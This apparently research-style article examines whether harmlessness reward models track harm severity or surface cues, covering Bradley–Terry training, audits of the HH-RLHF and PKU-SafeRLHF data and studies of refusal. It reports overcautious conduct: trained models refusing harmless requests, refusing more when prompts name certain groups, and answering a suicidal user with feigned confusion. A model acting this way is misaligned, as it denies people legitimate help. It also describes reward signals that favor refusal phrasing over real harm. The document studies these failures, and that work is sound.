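# Whether harmlessness reward models grade harm severity or surface cues

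## What a harmlessness reward model is and what grading severity would require

A harmlessness reward model is a neural network that takes in a request and a language model's response to it and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would judge less harmful. AI developers use these numbers to train chatbots and to choose among candidate answers. If the numbers measure how severe a harm is, a response that scores −6 should be a good deal worse than one that scores −1. It is unclear whether the scores track severity in this way or respond to things that often accompany harm without being harmful themselves, such as swear words, a dangerous-sounding topic, or the lack of an apologetic refusal.

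### From preference pairs to a score

Developers build a reward model out of an ordinary language model, which turns text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last of them to predict the next word. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe the usual conversion. The developers drop the word-predicting part, feed in the request x and the response y as one continuous text, and take the vector h that the top layer produces at the very end of it. They multiply that vector by a column of learned weights w:

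r(x, y) = h · w

The model outputs a single number, the reward. In an example from the same paper, a short, correct answer about mitochondria gets 1.23 and a long, wrong one gets −0.92. Huo and colleagues point out that these two numbers don't show whether the model responded to the error, the length or both. Rewards for harmful responses are ambiguous in the same way.

The weights come from training on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. Training adjusts the network until the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher. An early and influential harmlessness dataset came from the AI company Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model, try to provoke it, and pick the more harmful of two replies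 at each turn. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. Workers could try to get help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, or try to get the model to use toxic language. So one pair in the dataset might record a judgement about practical help with a crime, and the next a judgement about rude words.

The workers could also indicate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Training therefore treated "far more harmful" and "somewhat more harmful" the same way, which left some information about severity unused.

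A trained reward model can be used to train another language model, called the policy, through reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 responses to each question and computed an "advantage" for each one, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Adding ten to every score in the group, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. The update therefore depends on how the scores are spaced relative to one another, so the reward model would have to convey severity through that spacing.

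The other common use is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues mostly used n = 16 when they collected data this way. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which response is kept. A reward model could therefore pick good responses reliably and still give a policy scores during training that misrepresent which failures are severe. Bai and colleagues call the scores "not directly meaningful" and compare the differences between them.

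### Classifiers and judges in the same job

Two other kinds of system do the same work as reward models. One is the safety classifier, whose developers label examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy and train a model to reproduce the labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that covers eight categories of harmful output, from violence to copyright violation, and has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whom one asks. To produce this label, the team trained a strict and a lenient version of the classifier and marked the cases on which they disagreed. The team calls the three labels severity levels, which is a little misleading, because a disputed case can be more serious than a clear violation.

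An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare responses. It needs no safety training, and developers can change its standards by rewriting the prompt.

Preference-trained reward models, classifiers and LLM judges all now supply safety rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a classic safety reward model, trained on pairs that expert annotators had compared. The Qwen Team used its classifier as a reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that also receives earlier turns of the conversation or the intent behind a request, and Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, used an LLM judge to reward a model's reasoning as well as its answers. The names don't reliably show how these models were built. DeepSeek-AI's "safety reward model" is in effect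 a classifier, because it was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe on its own.

A classifier typically outputs a label or a probability, and neither measures how severe a harm is. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained models on the reward 1 − p, where p is the probability that a response is harmful. Suppose the policy behind such a classifier forbids insults. A response that is certainly a mild insult has a p near 1. A response that has a 60% chance of being a working recipe for poison has a p of 0.6, so it loses less reward than the insult. This would happen even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated.

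Rewards based only on safe or unsafe labels distinguish even less between degrees of harm. In one experiment, the Qwen Team gave a small model a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for anything else. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% (in the mode without visible reasoning), since refusing is the surest way to earn the reward. A second design capped the reward at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals, and scored everything else for helpfulness. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, which fixed the over-refusal, but the reward still didn't grade severity because the −10 cap is the same for an insult and a plan to kill a crowd.

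Lee and colleagues found that different systems for judging harm miss many of the same harmful responses. Jev, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities, confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful. Two open classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of those 30. If their errors were independent, Jev and Llama-Guard-3 would have shared only about 3 misses. The systems differed more in calibration. The average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy was 0.014 for Jev, compared with 0.049 and 0.056 for the two classifiers. The overlap in misses makes it reasonable to suspect that a weakness in one kind of system exists in the others. It doesn't establish this for reward models trained on preference pairs, because the comparison included only Jev, classifiers and LLM judges.

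### Severity, surface cues and four tests

Harm severity is how serious the harm is that a response causes or enables, not how offensive the response sounds. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the most fully developed public scale, which is used in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers from Peking University and its partners. The scale has four levels, including level 0 for "no harm".

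| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No harm | None |
| 1, minor | Slight discomfort or limited social effect; breaks no law | Personal measures suffice |
| 2, moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death; may break the law | Government or professional agencies |
| 3, severe | Strikes groups; mass casualties, economic or environmental disaster | National or international resources |

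The scale mostly tracks how many people a harm reaches and who has to deal with the consequences. This has odd results, such as rating a single killing as moderate and having no severe level for copyright infringement or minor level for human trafficking. The examples for "insulting behavior" make a surface cue part of the definition of harm by listing foul language as a minor harm, so an annotator who followed them literally could mark a good-natured joke as harmful because of its vocabulary.

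A surface cue is a feature of wording or topic that often accompanies harm or safety but doesn't itself make a text harmful or safe. The three most important kinds are offensive vocabulary, refusal phrasing and topic keywords. Offensive vocabulary includes swearing, slurs and insults. Refusal phrasing is the stock language models use to decline requests, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Topic keywords are words like "bomb" or "poison", which appear in dangerous instructions but also in history lessons, crime novels and first-aid advice. The Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that its classifier would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. In that pair, "make" no longer distinguishes the unsafe prompt from the safe one, but "bomb" still does.

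Four tests help distinguish a reward model that grades severity from one that follows surface cues. A model passes the detection test if it scores harmful responses below harmless ones. It passes the ordering test if it scores more severe harms below milder ones, which takes at least two harmful responses of different severity to check. The proportionality test is stricter because the score gaps must also grow with the difference in severity. A model passes the invariance test if its score stays the same when the wording changes but the harm does not. No single test is enough, since a model that gave every response the same score would pass the invariance test.

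An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. It compares four replies to the same request for how to poison a town's reservoir: a courteous set of instructions that would work, a harmless joke with three swear words, a mild insult to the person asking, and a polite refusal. The severity grader subtracts two points per level of the scale, which treats the levels as evenly spaced. The cue follower subtracts one point for each offensive word and two for each alarming keyword, and adds two for a refusal phrase. The instructions use trade names and dry technical language, so they contain none of the alarming keywords. The last column is a safe/unsafe classifier that is always correct.

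| Reply | Severity level | Severity grader | Cue follower | Error-free classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous poisoning instructions | 3 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rude, harmless joke | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Mild insult | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Polite refusal | 0 | 0 | +2 | 1 |

The cue follower gets two of the four comparisons between a harmful and a harmless reply right, both involving the refusal. It fails ordering because it scores the poisoning instructions above the insult, and it fails invariance because removing the swearing from the joke raises the joke's score by three. The classifier gets all four comparisons right but ranks neither harmful reply as worse than the other. Only the severity grader penalizes the instructions more than the insult, with a penalty three times as large.

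In all three columns, though, the refusal beats both the poisoning instructions and the insult. A test containing only pairs like these, each matching a refusal against a harmful reply, could not distinguish the three systems, however many pairs it had.

These differences would affect training. If DeepSeek-AI's formula is applied to the four replies as one group, the poisoning instructions get an advantage of −1.63 under the severity grader and the insult gets 0, so the update makes the instructions much less likely and leaves the insult roughly alone. Under the classifier, both get −1. Under the cue follower, the instructions get +0.28, so training would make them slightly more likely, while the joke gets the heaviest penalty, at −1.39.

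Real data rarely separates severity from wording this neatly. Ji and colleagues trained a "cost model" on pairs of responses and on labels marking each response as harmful or harmless, then compared its scores with safety grades from human annotators. The scores got worse as the grades did, and the model's zero point fell at the annotators' boundary between safe and unsafe. The zero point is unsurprising because the training labels taught the model where to put it. The trend among the unsafe grades is more interesting, since it is some evidence that the model orders harmful responses by severity. But both severity and wording could vary across the responses, and if the graver ones also contained more alarming words, a model that followed surface cues could have produced a similar trend.

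### A human yardstick

Proportionality needs more than ordered levels. The PKU-SafeRLHF scale doesn't specify whether the step from minor to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to severe, and equal steps seem unlikely for harms that range from an insult to one death to mass casualties. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) came closer to a continuous measure by having 100 people in the United States rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100, on the assumption that an AI assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer. The scale was anchored at the bottom by a question about the weather in Seattle and at the top by one about trafficking children across borders.

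A language model wrote the prompts by rewriting each of several thousand seed requests at eleven intended levels of harm, from 0.0 to 1.0. The researchers then selected 150, with a design that called for 84% of them to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The human ratings correlated moderately with the intended levels, at 0.59 (Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match in order). The selection probably lowers this figure, since a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. People had little trouble at the extremes, where a few plainly harmful prompts, included as a check, averaged 92 and a few plainly benign ones averaged 6.6.

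Disagreement was greatest for intended levels between 0.4 and 0.8. One prompt that divided people asked which tools or objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime drew higher ratings, and those involving psychological or social harm drew lower ones. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation, whereas features of the prompts explained 27%. Because people disagree about borderline requests, a reward model's score for one may differ from the average rating and still match what many people think.

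Li and colleagues tested models against the ratings on 50 held-out prompts, measuring the average distance between prediction and rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guessing was off by 0.386, and GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge without examples, was off by 0.263. WildGuard was off by 0.364 when the researchers used its probabilities and by 0.403, worse than guessing, when they used its yes-or-no labels. This shows that a safety label can be a poor stand-in for severity, but it doesn't prove that WildGuard puts harms in the wrong order. A label has to be 0 or 1, so on a set with many middling prompts it will be far from many ratings even when the order is right. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.195, when it saw examples of one person's ratings and predicted that person's other ratings. Its error rose to 0.256 when the examples were average ratings.

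The test covered general models acting as judges (GPT, Claude and Qwen), WildGuard, and SafetyAnalyst, which lists the possible harms and benefits of a request and adds them up. None was a reward model trained on preference pairs. Testing one would require writing out the helpful and accurate answer that the raters imagined for each of the 150 prompts, because the ratings are of prompts and a reward model scores responses.

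## What training on pairs can and cannot teach about severity

Unlike the 0-to-100 ratings that Li and colleagues collected, a preference pair records only which of two responses is less harmful, not by how much. Training on pairs still produces score gaps of specific sizes, but whether those sizes are related to severity depends on the formula that turns choices into scores.

### The Bradley–Terry model

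The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from pairwise comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the model to learn rewards from people's comparisons of short video clips. They liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

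Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss to minimize is

L = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, falls towards zero as the preferred response's lead grows, and rises above 0.69 when the model scores the rejected response higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

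### Why the gap measures agreement

Suppose raters compare a polite refusal with a mild insult and prefer the refusal 95% of the time. Averaged over their choices, the loss is lowest when the model also predicts 95%, which takes a score gap of

d = ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

Now the same raters compare the refusal with working bomb instructions, and again 95% of them prefer the refusal. The best gap is again 2.94. The bomb could kill a roomful of people, while the insult might upset someone for a few hours. The formula has no term for that difference, so the gap reflects how consistently raters agree rather than how severe the harm is.

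Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the same point in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* by comparing a spelling mistake with dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two corrections as equally important.

Raters couldn't realistically fix this by agreeing more about graver harms. For the bomb instructions to lose ten times as many points as the insult, the gap would have to be 29.4, and only about one choice in six trillion could go the other way. People click the wrong button far more often. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Half of those answers would be right by luck, so agreement would be at most 95% even when the better option is obvious. They built this error rate into their formula, but under the plain formula it would cap the gap for any directly compared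 pair at 2.94.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that with enough comparisons a network's scores converge on the true values, up to an added constant. This seems to imply that pairs can teach how much worse one response is than another. The proof assumes that every response has a fixed true value, that each rater judges it with a personal bias, and that differences between these biases follow the same distribution for all prompts and responses. Under this last assumption, one point of score stands for a fixed amount of rater noise. If raters can tell one death from ten as reliably as they can tell ten from a hundred, the two gaps in score are equal, although the first difference is 9 lives and the second is 90.

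Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure strength of preference directly by asking five people how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had seen any amounts, but the result suggests that choices leave out a good deal about how much people care.

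Real datasets also rarely contain an agreement rate such as 95% for a particular pair, because usually only one rater judges it. A single label amounts to 100% agreement, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that fitting such labels exactly could push the gap between the two scores towards infinity. The main reason this doesn't happen is that a network gives similar responses similar scores. The gap for one pair therefore depends on how often responses of one kind beat responses of another kind across the whole dataset, and the network has to learn these kinds itself.

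### Harms under different prompts

Add a constant c(x), which depends only on the prompt, to every score under that prompt. It appears in both scores of the pair and cancels:

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x doesn't change the loss. Suppose the insult and the bomb instructions answer different prompts. Under each prompt, a refusal scores 0 and the harmful response scores −2.94. Adding five points to every response under the bomb prompt raises the instructions to 2.06, five points above the insult. The loss stays the same because the training data only compare responses to the same prompt.

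The constant does not affect best-of-n sampling or DeepSeek-R1's advantage formula, since both compare responses to a single prompt. It becomes a problem when someone filters a mixed dataset by score or uses scores to weigh one moral consideration against another. In a related result, Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method that receives only choices between responses can always find the model people would most prefer. In their example, one model fixes a medical error worth 100 units, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 units each. If only wins are counted, the second model comes out ahead by two to one.

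A reward model that ranks responses well within prompts may not rank them well across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained matched reward models on responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The first version learned to match each prompt's average rating, and the second learned only the differences within prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the second version ordered slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version picked the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the second version's picks averaged 0.118 points lower. The study measured helpfulness, but the same algebra applies to harm.

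### Why the push fades

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model after seeing a pair, as

∇L = (σ(d) − 1) × ∇(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where d is the current score gap. The first factor is the prediction error. Its size is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.05 at a gap of 2.94, and about 0.0025 at a gap of 6. In the 95% example, nineteen labels in twenty widen the gap with a force of 0.05 each and the twentieth narrows it with a force of 0.95. These cancel, so the gap settles at 2.94.

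If raters are unanimous, training keeps widening the gap between the two scores, but the widening soon slows. In the simplest case, where one gap moves freely, ten times as much training adds only about 2.3 points. This is true for both the insult and the bomb instructions, so the final gap depends more on how long the developers trained than on either harm. The loss does not require a wider gap for a worse harm unless developers add a margin term that requires a larger lead. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) use such a term in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*.

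The second factor creates another problem, because Xie and colleagues show that it tends to grow with the distance between the two responses' internal vectors, the h from which the model computes its score. On RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, the responses in safety pairs were much further apart than those in reasoning pairs, which produced the smallest updates. A refusal and a harmful answer look very different. Two poison recipes that differ in a single ingredient, one lethal and the other inert, probably lie close together, so the pair would produce a weak update even though it carries the information about severity that other pairs lack.

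### How a cheap cue takes over

In a hypothetical dataset, exactly one response in each pair contains a refusal phrase. That response is preferred in 95% of pairs and rejected in the other 5%. A model that detects only the phrase, and adds 2.94 points for it, cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.20. If the exceptions are random rater errors, a model that graded harm perfectly could do no better on this dataset. If the exceptions reflect something about harm, the loss can still fall, but each pair in the 95% now contributes very little to the gradient.

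The cue is also easier to learn than severity, because refusals reuse a small set of phrases, while severity can depend on whether a recipe would work and how many people it would reach. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this failure for politeness. If many preferred responses are polite, training may raise the weight of politeness even where it is irrelevant.

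Something like this seems to happen with refusals. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on only the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. They tested the models on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The models chose correctly 98.67% of the time when the right response was to refuse, but only 5.76% of the time when it was to answer, where random guessing would give about 50%. A model that scores refusals higher whatever the request would produce this pattern. Larger models might do better, since these came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and may have been too small to recognize a harmless request.

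### How severity could get in anyway

Pair training might still teach severity. Agreement might rise with severity, in which case the gaps would carry some information about it. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rating AI responses disagreed most often over whether a response was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and almost never gave ratings from opposite ends of the scale. Doubtful cases like these should produce smaller gaps than clear ones.

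The pattern isn't universal. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports notable disagreement at the top of the harm scale for responses from one model, Pixtral 12B. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses a dataset of social media posts. For 43% of the disputed test posts, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, found the most agreement on physical harm and stereotyping and the least on pity and erasure. That difference seems to reflect how visible the harm is as much as how bad it is.

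*DisaBench* supports comparisons in one respect. Its four raters had median harm ratings ranging from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Asking raters which of two responses is worse removes this difference in how they use the scale.

Pairs in which both responses are harmful can teach severity more directly. L. L. Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927) used paired comparisons to measure the seriousness of crimes. Trynes (1993) repeated the exercise in New Zealand with 78 students and army personnel, who judged all 45 pairs from a list of ten crimes ranging from murder to cannabis use. Participants were unanimous on so many pairs that Trynes had to use a scaling method designed for incomplete data. A unanimous judgment shows which crime is considered more serious but not by how much, so the differences have to be estimated from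 crimes close enough in seriousness for people to disagree about them.

The same method works in the Bradley–Terry model because reward gaps add up. Suppose four replies to one prompt are a refusal, an insult, lock-picking instructions and bomb instructions, and raters prefer each to the next 95% of the time. The bomb instructions then score 8.83 points below the refusal, three times as far below it as the insult. Sun and colleagues' analysis also favours close comparisons, because an error in the estimated preference probability p produces an error in the gap roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. This multiplier is 4 at 50% agreement, 21 at 95% and about 1,000 at 99.9%. They see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and comparing responses to different prompts would help determine the prompt constants.

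All this depends on the data containing such pairs. If raters also compare the refusal with the bomb instructions directly, and random errors limit their agreement to 95%, those labels will reduce the reward gap between the two from 8.83 towards 2.94.

The last route is generalization. A reward model can't have a separate constant for every prompt, because it applies one set of weights to internal vectors inherited from a language model. If those vectors already represent severity, pairs from a few prompts might be enough to make scores track severity on other prompts. Huo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors of Llama-2-13B-Chat, which is a chat model, not a reward model. The classifier sorted responses into harmless, slightly harmful and more harmful with 73.1% accuracy. But the top class merged moderate and severe harm, so the result doesn't show that the vectors distinguish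 one death from a massacre.

Two experiments give better evidence that prompt constants aren't arbitrary in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six published reward models and subtracted each prompt's average score, which removes the constant and keeps every within-prompt ranking. This should have improved selection across prompts if the constants were noise, but it made selection worse for all six models, and the three trained on pairs lost 0.15 to 0.33 points of helpfulness. Kaufmann and colleagues used artificial data with known true values and found that the score gaps in Bradley–Terry models correlated in size with the true gaps. This held even when the simulated raters never made mistakes, so there was no disagreement to indicate preference strength. Neither experiment involved harm, but both make it hard to argue from the loss function alone that scores must be meaningless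 across prompts.

### Predictions for the four tests

The mechanisms make different predictions, which the table gives for a model in which one of them dominates.

| Mechanism | Detection | Ordering | Proportionality | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps follow agreement | Pass | Pass only where agreement rises with severity | Fail; gaps level off once raters agree | Pass if wording doesn't sway raters |
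| Free prompt constant | Pass within a prompt, unreliable across prompts | Same | Same | Pass if only the response changes; may fail if the prompt does |
| Shrinking gradient | Pass | Weak among harms that all rank far below a refusal | Fail at the severe end | No prediction |
| Cheap cue | Pass where the cue accompanies harm or safety | Follows the cue | Fail | Fail |
| Pairs of two harmful responses | Pass | Pass for the kinds of harm compared | Partial pass, if agreement tracks differences in severity | Pass if wording and harm vary separately in the data |
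| Generalization from inherited vectors | Pass | Pass, including across prompts | Uncertain | Pass if the vectors separate harm from wording |

Several mechanisms can operate in the same model, so a single failure may have more than one explanation. If the model misorders responses to different prompts but not responses to the same prompt, that would suggest the prompt constant is the cause. If the errors persist among responses to the same prompt, and changing the refusal phrases or keywords reverses them, a surface cue is the more likely cause.

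## What audits of the training data show

Whether a reward model learns to grade severity or surface cues depends a good deal on its training pairs. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF, the public version of the preference data that Anthropic collected in 2022, and labelled several thousand of its conversations by hand. Developers had already trained more than 200 models on the dataset. HH-RLHF doesn't record how severe a harm is. Two later datasets from Peking University and its partners do, but very little of that information goes directly into the scores of the models trained on them.

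### How Anthropic collected the harmlessness pairs

The harmlessness part makes up about a quarter of HH-RLHF. At each turn, the crowdworker picked the more harmful reply, the conversation continued from it, and the dataset marks the other reply as preferred. A reply can therefore be marked "preferred" without anyone having thought it was good.

Bai and colleagues did not define harm for the workers, but they instructed them to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. Two of those three words describe manner. A later message to the regular workers suggested treating factual errors about important matters as harmful too, and proposed trick questions, such as why machine screws are important when cooking pasta. "More harmful" could therefore mean ruder, more useful to a criminal, or more wrong.

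The researchers didn't filter crowdworkers by how well their choices matched other people's. They later found that Anthropic staff agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The check used about 320 comparisons from a test set that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so agreement on harm alone could be higher or lower.

Bai and colleagues came to see the "pick the worse reply" rule as a mistake for training. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, the later turns rarely contained a thoughtful response to a bad request. Models therefore learned what to avoid but very little about what to do instead. The researchers thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score. Earlier in the project, many of their trained chatbots recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

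### What the preferred replies look like

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labelled a random 10% of the 42,000 preferred conversations, or about 4,200. They accepted the crowdworkers' view of what counted as a harmful request and looked only at how the preferred reply dealt with it.

| Label | What the preferred reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
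| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Produces nonsense, repeats the question, asks for more information or claims not to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Goes along with the request, or expresses harmful opinions about a minority group | 43.7% |

The percentages are less exact than they look. Sampling error is only one or two points, but most conversations had a single annotator, who was also one of the paper's authors. A second round of labels for 400 conversations gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and this value means that the two labels matched for roughly 70% of conversations. In one disputed reply, the model wished that the Black Lives Matter movement would be less confrontational, which one annotator called harmful and another acceptable. The overall shares barely moved between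 rounds, so the broad picture probably holds. (The published counts for one of the rounds add up to 413, so at least one of them must be a misprint.)

Among the preferred replies that weren't harmful, 79% were unhelpful, meaning they were harmless because the model had failed. One user asked for a list of perverse words and got a placeholder, "<one of the words from the list>". A model trained on these pairs could learn to treat confused replies as safe, just as it could learn to reward refusal phrases. Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that such low-quality data explains part of the supposed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. About half of the 100 influential papers they surveyed attribute the trade-off to safety itself.

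The strength of confusion as a cue depends on how often the rejected replies failed in the same way, which Chehbouni and colleagues didn't measure. If 20% of them did, and the two replies in a pair fail independently, then in pairs with exactly one unhelpful reply, that reply would be the preferred one 76% of the time. If 40% of the rejected replies were unhelpful, the figure would drop to 55%, and confusion would barely predict which reply was preferred.

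Even with that number, an audit could show only which cues a model could learn. Finding out which ones it has learned requires testing the model. Bai and colleagues report one suggestive result, that reward models trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. Models that had learned to reward either confusion or refusals would behave this way.

The 43.7% of pairs in which the preferred reply is harmful are the ones that can teach a reward model to order harms, because the worker judged the rejected reply to be even worse. The dataset should contain around 18,000 of these comparisons between two harmful replies. Chehbouni and colleagues call such pairs an "illusion of choice" because the worker had no harmless reply to leave as the preferred one, which is a fair complaint if the aim is to teach good behaviour.

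Many of the preference pairs may contain little information about severity. In one example from the audit, a user posing as a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The preferred reply asks whether he has any "homeless friends" to choose from, and the rejected reply suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. It is hard to say which is worse, and the audit notes that the two replies in a pair often mean the same thing. Because both replies in a pair answer the same request, a comparison between, say, an insult and working bomb instructions would be rare.

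### From alphabet soup to violent crime

Chehbouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the workers' prompts into ten groups by similarity. Nine groups cover racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence and drugs. The tenth, which they labelled "irrelevant", includes a question about what noises dinosaurs made. Elsewhere in the data, one worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about bestiality and violent crimes.

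The dataset has no severity labels, so the alphabet soup pair counts as much as a pair about a violent crime. The preferences don't show how severe the harm is in one prompt relative to another, because each preference compares two replies to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to the reward for every reply to a prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged.

Vocabulary separates the two parts of the dataset very well. Words that are unusually common in the harmlessness part tend to be slurs or to concern crime, while "oregano" and "squash" are typical of the helpfulness part. Both replies in a pair share the same prompt, so a word in the prompt can favour one reply only in combination with a difference between the replies, such as a refusal. A model trained on both parts could learn to reward refusals when the prompt contains a slur and answers when it mentions squash, and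 it would get many pairs right without assessing what harm a reply might do.

### Identity terms and the filtering experiment

The same problem affects words for groups of people. Chehbouni and colleagues counted uses of 50 identity terms and found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness prompts. A model could learn from this to treat the mention of some groups as a warning sign.

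To test this, the researchers trained three small language models: one on only the helpfulness data, one on the full dataset, and one on the dataset without the pairs whose prompts contained an identity term, which were about 4% of the training pairs. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then gave the models prompts from XSTest, the set of dangerous and dangerous-sounding requests, and counted responses with phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals.

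| Base model | Safe prompts: helpful only | Safe: full | Safe: filtered | Unsafe prompts: helpful only | Unsafe: full | Unsafe: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Filtering reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models. But it reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so some of the effect may have come from training on less harmlessness data. Training a model on data with the same number of pairs removed at random would have settled this, but the researchers didn't do so.

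In a second, more convincing test, the researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 harmless questions about demographic groups, so that only the group changed. The refusal rate should have stayed the same, but GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

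The refusals were often apologies for not understanding the prompt. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part alone. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data produced an apology and a claim not to understand the question. The training did make the models less toxic. Given a toxic prompt, the chance that GPT-2 would produce at least one toxic output in 25 tries fell from 54% to 16%, though repeated apologies for not understanding would also lower that figure.

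These results may not apply to reward models. Before the preference training, Chehbouni and colleagues trained each model to imitate the preferred replies in its dataset, which for the full version included the failed replies from the harmlessness part. The models could have learned the confused apologies through this imitation, whereas a reward model only scores replies.

A policy that did train against a reward model shows some evidence of the same habit. Bai and colleagues published their assistant's answers to a list of sensitive questions. For each question, they chose the median of 17 answers as ranked by their reward model. When asked "What should I do if I don't want to live anymore?", the assistant replied that it didn't understand and asked for clarification. It gave much the same reply to someone whose aunt ties them to a radiator. But it gave detailed and sensible advice about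 a possible HIV infection, so it didn't respond this way to every serious topic.

### PKU-SafeRLHF and its severity labels

PKU-SafeRLHF has labels for safety, harm category and severity, which HH-RLHF lacks. Ji and colleagues marked about 265,000 question–answer pairs as safe or unsafe. They gave the unsafe pairs harm categories from a list of 19 and rated their severity as minor, moderate or severe.

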